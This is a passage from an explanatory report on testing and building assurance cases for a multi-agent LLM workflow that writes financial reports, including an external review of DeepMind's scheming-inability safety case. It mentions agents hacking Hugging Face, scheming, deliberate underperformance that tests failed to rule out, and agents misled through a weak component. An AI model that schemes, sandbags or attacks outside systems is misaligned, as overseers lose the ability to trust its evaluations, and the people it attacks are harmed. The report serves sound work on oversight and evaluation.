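| The search tool or harness failed | 0 | 2 |

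The workflow answered correctly for 42 of the 50 filings, or 84%. If the firm leaves out the two runs in which a tool or the harness failed, the figure is 42 of 48, or 87.5%. The first figure is closer to what clients would get if nobody restarted failed runs. The second is better for deciding whether to replace a model. The firm should publish the counts with whichever percentage it chooses, and should decide how to treat failed runs before it sees which choice gives the better score.

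Some runs fit more than one row. Opus, for example, ran out of space for its answer partly because of a limit in the system and partly because the agent wrote too much. Zhu and colleagues recommend that a test detect interruptions in outside services and stop, so that they aren't recorded as low scores. The harness should also record when it supplies an answer itself, since it supplied the answers in the crashed Magentic-One runs.

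### Having someone else repeat the test

Outsiders can catch mistakes that the original testers have stopped noticing, but they need access to the test. Chandra and colleagues published their problems and full configuration so that others could repeat the test, but future models may train on the problems. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent this, which makes it harder for others to check the tasks and answer keys. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although according to Faisal it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. As a compromise, a tester could show private tasks to a few qualified reviewers and publish a new set from time to time.

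Outside reviewers can also study an incident that nobody would want to repeat. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI after its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers an initial eight weeks and gives the investigators access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Preparing for the investigation led Anthropic to discover the fourth incident.

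Repeating an evaluation is most informative when the repeat doesn't reuse the part that may be faulty. A second laboratory that ran the same partner's cybersecurity tests could have had the same open connection, and agreement between the two laboratories would not have revealed the problem. If the firm hires somebody to check its 90%, that person should choose new filings and take the growth figures directly from them, without seeing the firm's answer key.

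## Joining the evidence into an assurance case

Even if an outsider confirms the investment firm's test result, the firm still has to decide whether to let the workflow write reports for clients. It has test scores, gate logs, human labels and searched transcripts, but none of these is enough on its own to justify a decision. An assurance case combines them into a written argument that other people can inspect and challenge.

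Assurance cases come from dangerous industries. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces them to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Most of the literature is therefore about safety cases, but the same structure works for a claim about wrong figures.

### Claims, arguments and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu et al., 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case: a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The argument is the easiest part to leave out, as the firm would if it wrote only "200 figures were correct, so the workflow is accurate".

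Hawkins gives an example assurance case for an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The person writing the case first defines "adequately safe" and "routine use", then splits the claim by hazard into low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The writer keeps splitting each sub-claim until evidence can support it directly. After each level, Hawkins has the writer stop and look for objections, while there is still time to change the pump.

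A specific objection of this kind is a defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack:

- A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think the claim is false, such as a client's complaint about a wrong growth rate.
- An undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence. For example, the employee who wrote the answer key may have used the same garbled tables as the Researcher.
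- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. The test results may be accurate, but if they all come from old filings, they may not support a claim about new ones.

The firm can answer a defeater by changing the workflow, collecting better evidence or weakening the claim. It can also dismiss the defeater. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason for a dismissal and the assumptions behind it, so that a reviewer can reopen the question if the assumptions stop being true.

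### A partial case for the investment firm

The firm wants to claim that no wrong figure reaches a client report more than once in 1,000 reports. This could mean two things. If the long-run rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, a batch of 1,000 reports will contain two or more bad ones about 26% of the time. To be 95% sure of at most one in a given batch, the firm would need a rate of about 1 in 2,800. Suppose it means the long-run rate, and writes:

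"At most 1 in 1,000 growth reports sent to clients contains a figure that doesn't match the company's filing for the stated item and year. This applies to annual reports in English from US-listed companies, with the current models, prompts and tools."

The claim covers only wrong figures. A report could satisfy it and still mislead a client by omitting the footnote about restated revenue, so the firm needs a separate claim about omissions.

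A wrong figure can reach a client if the checks miss it or if the report goes out without passing them. The firm might allow 2% of drafts to contain a wrong figure and the checks to miss 4% of those, which gives 0.8 bad reports per 1,000. If the overall limit is 1 per 1,000, that leaves 0.2 per 1,000 for reports that go out without passing the checks.

| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | A defeater to answer |
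|---|---|---|
| At most 2% of drafts contain a wrong figure | 149 drafts checked by people with no errors, or about 310 with at most two | The agents found some answers in news articles |
| The checks stop at least 96% of wrong drafts | 74 wrong drafts, all stopped | The gate reads the same garbled table as the Researcher |
| At most 1 report in 5,000 skips the checks and contains a wrong figure | A review of the harness code, plus tests that crash each agent in turn | The harness invents a report after a crash |
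| Live filings resemble the test filings | A comparison of industries, formats and dates, plus regular samples of live reports | Companies have adopted a new table layout |
| The models, prompts and tools are the same as in the tests | Version records and a fixed set of filings run every day | The vendor has changed a model without notice |

The test counts give 95% confidence for each sub-claim separately. They assume independent results, as in the earlier calculations of run counts.

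Splitting the claim doesn't make it less work to prove. If 2% of drafts are wrong, the firm needs about 3,700 drafts to collect 74 natural mistakes. Testing the complete workflow directly would take 2,995 reports in a row without a wrong figure. Planting mistakes takes less work, but planted mistakes can be easier to catch than real ones. The split is useful because it shows the firm where the weak point is and what it has to retest later.

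The third sub-claim needs a different kind of evidence, because demonstrating a rate of 1 in 5,000 by testing would take about 15,000 reports. The firm can instead build the harness so that a report can reach the client by only one route, which requires a recorded pass from every gate. Trace contracts like those of Paduraru and colleagues can supply the record. The case doesn't rely on the agents' reasoning traces, since newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down.

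### A gap that stays open

The firm can answer the defeater about garbled tables by comparing revenue with the machine-readable figures that companies file. But suppose one report in five also gives adjusted profit, which each company defines for itself and which isn't in the machine-readable data. People check a sample and find that 2% of these figures are still wrong after all the automatic checks. That adds 4 bad reports per 1,000, four times the total the claim allows.

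The firm could narrow the use by leaving adjusted profit out of the reports. This is the cheapest solution if clients can do without that figure.

The firm could also have a person compare every adjusted profit figure with the original filing. If the firm can bring all other errors down to 0.5 per 1,000, the reviewer must catch at least 87.5% of the wrong adjusted figures. The firm shouldn't assume that people are this reliable. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers who approve many outputs start to trust them too readily, and recommend adding known errors to the normal workload to measure how many they catch. If a reviewer caught all 23 of 23 known errors, that would support a catch rate of at least 87.5% with 95% confidence.

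If clients insist on adjusted profit and the firm can't provide a good enough reviewer, it shouldn't deploy the workflow for client reports. Its own analysts could still use the drafts to decide which companies to study, but that use needs its own claim.

A firm may also have too few tests. With 600 reports and no failures, it can claim a failure rate of at most about 5 in 1,000. While it collects the other 2,395 reports it needs, it could have people check each one before release and record the workflow's errors before correcting them. At 50 reports a week, this would take about 48 weeks, and the vendor may well replace the model before then.

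### Why good agents don't add up to a good workflow

Testing the Researcher, Analyst, Writer and Reviewer separately and combining the results can miss errors that arise when they work together, although it would be much easier than testing them together. Suppose a company restated last year's revenue from $400 million to $420 million. The Researcher's tests reward it for extracting the original figure, while the Analyst's tests always supply restated figures. Both agents pass, but together they report growth of 15% when the comparable figure is 9.5%. Neither set of tests checks whether the two agents mean the same thing by "last year's revenue".

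*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a general version of this for dangerous capabilities. Two agents that can't reach a forbidden goal alone may reach it together if the goal requires something from each. For example, one agent can read clients' holdings but can't contact outsiders, while another can send emails but can't read the holdings. The proof needs only three capabilities. It shows that testing agents separately can't guarantee they are safe in combination, but it doesn't show how often combinations go wrong.

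Experiments on real products gave similar results. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) reports that systems such as Claude Code and Codex can be misled through a weak component, and that testing the orchestrator's safety doesn't measure the safety of the whole system. The best predictor of a wrong answer was whether the agent saw the original evidence when it decided, which is another reason to give the Reviewer the filing.

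The paper concludes that a system's safety depends largely on that of its least safe agent. This is a useful warning, but it can overestimate or underestimate a workflow's reliability. In the restatement example, both agents were reliable on their own tests and still produced a wrong figure. A good gate, by contrast, can make a workflow more reliable than its worst agent.

Tests of single agents still belong in the assurance case. Assume-guarantee contracts can connect these tests if the contracts state which version of last year's revenue each agent uses. The firm then needs to test the assembled workflow to find conditions missing from the contracts.

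### What to recheck after a change

An engineer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described how a vendor's model update can make a whole system better or worse even when its owner has changed nothing. Even a better model can cause trouble, because safeguards built around the old model's weaknesses may hinder the new one. A traditional safety case assumes its owner can freeze the approved configuration, as Lee and colleagues point out, but a firm that rents its models often can't.

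Kohl and colleagues recommend testing after any change to a prompt, tool, model or knowledge base. The assurance case helps the firm decide which tests to run.

| What changed | What the firm has to test again | What may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| The model or prompt of one agent | That agent, the whole workflow, and how well gates and graders catch the new mistakes | Tests of the gate's code on saved messages |
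| The tool that converts filings | Figures against original pages, and the whole workflow | Tests of the arithmetic check |
| A gate | Its missed errors and false alarms, and the whole workflow | The error rate of drafts made before the gate |
| A grader | Its agreement with human labels, and any score that relied on it | Scores from people or programs |
| The kind of company or report | Almost everything, including the claim | Tests that crash the harness |

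*AgentEval* (2026) gives an example of why a small change needs a wide test. A team replaced a structured instruction with a free-form one in a customer-service agent. The quality of the account-lookup step fell significantly, which made later steps worse too. Because the system scored each step separately, the team found the problem and reversed the change within hours.

In simulated updates, AgentEval detected 94% of the real declines, and 88% of its alarms were correct. These figures come from only 18 combinations of update and workflow. In live use it raised 23 alarms, of which 8 were clearly genuine, 12 were borderline and 3 were false, so somebody still has to investigate each one.

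*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent as soon as its model is updated and reinstating it only after it passes validation again, with no exceptions for agents in the top two tiers. This is sensible for client reports if the firm has a fallback, such as the previous model version or a person who writes the reports. The firm also has to know that the model has changed, so it should run the fixed set of filings in the partial case every day.

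There is less research on keeping an assurance case up to date than on most other parts of the problem. Mirto and colleagues classified 262 papers on validating agents and found 105 mainly about behaviour and 14 about whether evidence stays valid over time. They didn't judge the papers' quality, but a firm looking for a tested method of updating its case will have few to choose from.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

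In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case in which it argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer didn't intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its circumstances) to cause such harm. It used tests to argue that the model didn't have both abilities.

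*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an external review of this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They read the case separately before discussing it, so that they wouldn't all adopt the same view. They then checked its scope and logic, worked out for themselves how severe harm could come about, weighed the evidence, and wrote three counter-cases, which are arguments that the original case is inadequate. DeepMind clarified the top claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

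Many of the reviewers' findings concerned the wording of the claim. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" in the case, so the reviewers chose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. It was unclear whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The case also had no justified expiry date, although it relied on the model lacking certain abilities and DeepMind was likely to keep improving some of them.

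The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, because Knight's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Neither incident involved stealth, but both were accidents. They show that ordinary oversight can let a single disastrous change through, but they don't show that a scheming model could do the same on purpose.

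The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did poorly on DeepMind's test tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. The tasks were narrow, and DeepMind hadn't ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

These findings don't establish that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers judged the case by the stricter standard for deployment, though it was unclear whether DeepMind had used it to make a deployment decision or written it as research. They praised the case for being unusually explicit about its argument, which is partly why they could find so much to criticise.

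The review concerned one model, but several of its methods also suit workflows. The investment firm should define the assured system as the models plus the harness, tools and memory, and give the case an expiry date. It should also look for counterexamples to statements such as "a wrong figure can reach a client only by getting past the gates". The Magentic-One crashes are one, because the harness produced answers that no agent had written. An outsider could then write a counter-case to the firm's, starting from the claim that wrong figures will reach clients more often than once in 1,000 reports.

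Four person-months is too much work to repeat after every model update. A firm could commission one full review, then have the reviewer check only the affected sub-claims after each change.

### Do assurance cases work?

The best-known failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recounts how leaking fuel touched a hot pipe on Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, starting a fire that killed all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, which found that the safety case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". He also concluded that a properly prepared case would have saved the aircraft, so both critics and defenders of safety cases can cite him.

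The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a similar worry about AI developers. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* quotes him as saying that writing a safety case could have "bad epistemic effects on researchers" by making them argue for the model's safety.

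Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, respond to this bias by requiring a search for defeaters at every stage, and suggest counter-cases as one way to do this. The DeepMind review used their method and is some evidence that it works, since outsiders found serious problems that the published case hadn't resolved. But a firm can fill its case with defeaters that are easy to dismiss, which makes the argument look better tested than it is.

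Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, agree with part of Greenblatt's criticism but blame the way AI developers have used safety cases. They draw a comparison with aviation, where a plane is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. They argue that AI safety cases focus too much on whether testers found anything wrong at the end. The investment firm can't control how its vendor trained the model, but it can start the case before it builds the workflow and use the defeaters to guide the design.

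Leveson has also implied that industries prefer safety cases for commercial reasons. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* replies that complying with safety cases was neither cheap nor easy, and gave companies more responsibility for managing risk. This answers Leveson's point about motives, but it doesn't show that safety cases prevented accidents.

False precision is harder to deal with. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small piece of a case about cyberattacks, with seven parts that all had to hold. Being 95% confident in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). People probably can't distinguish 99.3% from 98% by judgment, yet seven parts at 98% would give only 87% confidence in the conclusion. The calculation assumes that the parts are independent, and several separate arguments for the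 same claim could give more confidence in it.

The firm also has to keep the error rate in its claim apart from its confidence in the argument. Suppose it is 95% confident that the rate is 1 in 1,000, but if the argument is wrong, the rate could be 20 in 1,000. The average is then

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95

or nearly 2 bad reports per 1,000. About half of the expected errors come from the 5% chance that the argument has failed. More tests of the same kind won't remove that doubt if the problem is, say, an answer key with the same mistakes as the workflow.

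Barrett, Fox and colleagues still find the exercise useful, because estimating confidence forces people to examine the weak parts of a case. The DeepMind reviewers had a similar experience when they weighed the evidence. They reported their judgments in words such as "moderate" and "weak". It makes sense for the firm to use numbers where it has counted something and words where it relies on judgment.

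It is still unclear whether assurance cases make systems safer overall. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* finds a large literature on how to structure and review them but very little that tests whether they work. An assurance case does make it easier for someone else to find a missing step, which is a good reason for the firm to write one even without proof of a wider benefit.

### What guidance and law ask for

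*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) is the guidance closest to the firm's situation. This Australian report, which the Gradient Institute published with government support, is written for organisations that control all of their agents. It describes six ways such systems fail, including cascading errors and agents conforming to one another. It recommends testing in stages, from simulations to gradually wider use, and comparing several kinds of evidence, because any one test may not measure what it is meant to. It leaves the organisation to decide whether a risk is acceptable, so it can help with the firm's sub-claims but can't supply the figure of 1 in 1,000.

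The follow-up, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, appeared on 10 August 2026 under the name of Australia's AI Safety Institute. The Gradient Institute prepared it for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It is official guidance only in a limited sense, because Reid and colleagues state that the analysis and conclusions are their own and that publication doesn't commit the government to any course of action. They offer a range of controls but don't prescribe any.

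The framework divides deployments into those governed by one organisation, by several organisations under shared rules, or by nobody in particular. The investment firm belongs in the first group until a client uses an agent to question the firm's agents about a report. The system then includes an agent that the firm doesn't govern, so tests of the firm's four agents no longer cover all of it. For the first group, Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole system in a controlled setting, starting with few agents and a limited set of actions. They acknowledge that good methods and standards for this don't exist yet.

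Other official texts on agents from 2026 include *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate released with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Reid and colleagues recommend both for governing single agents, as a foundation for their own work on interactions.

The US Food and Drug Administration has final guidance on predetermined change control plans for medical devices that use AI. In such a plan, a manufacturer sets out in advance which changes it intends to make to a device and how it will test them. The guidance therefore covers the process of changing the device, and covers the device's output only as far as the tests measure it. It doesn't require the manufacturer to show that the device reasons correctly. The European Union's Medical Devices Regulation is binding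 law, and Mirto and colleagues highlight its duties on documentation and surveillance after sale, which also concern process.

A hospital would need more than this to rely on a workflow of agents. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who once received bleomycin, a cancer drug that can make high levels of oxygen dangerous to the lungs even years later. A summary for the anaesthetist could be correct in every sentence and still leave out the bleomycin. The paper proposes a safety argument based on checks of the output at several points, with a person intervening when AI graders disagree. That would help with doubtful cases, but not with an omission that all the graders overlook.

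In finance, US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve expects its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that the bulletin excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore doesn't cover the reasoning, output or process of a workflow like the investment firm's, even if a large bank runs it.
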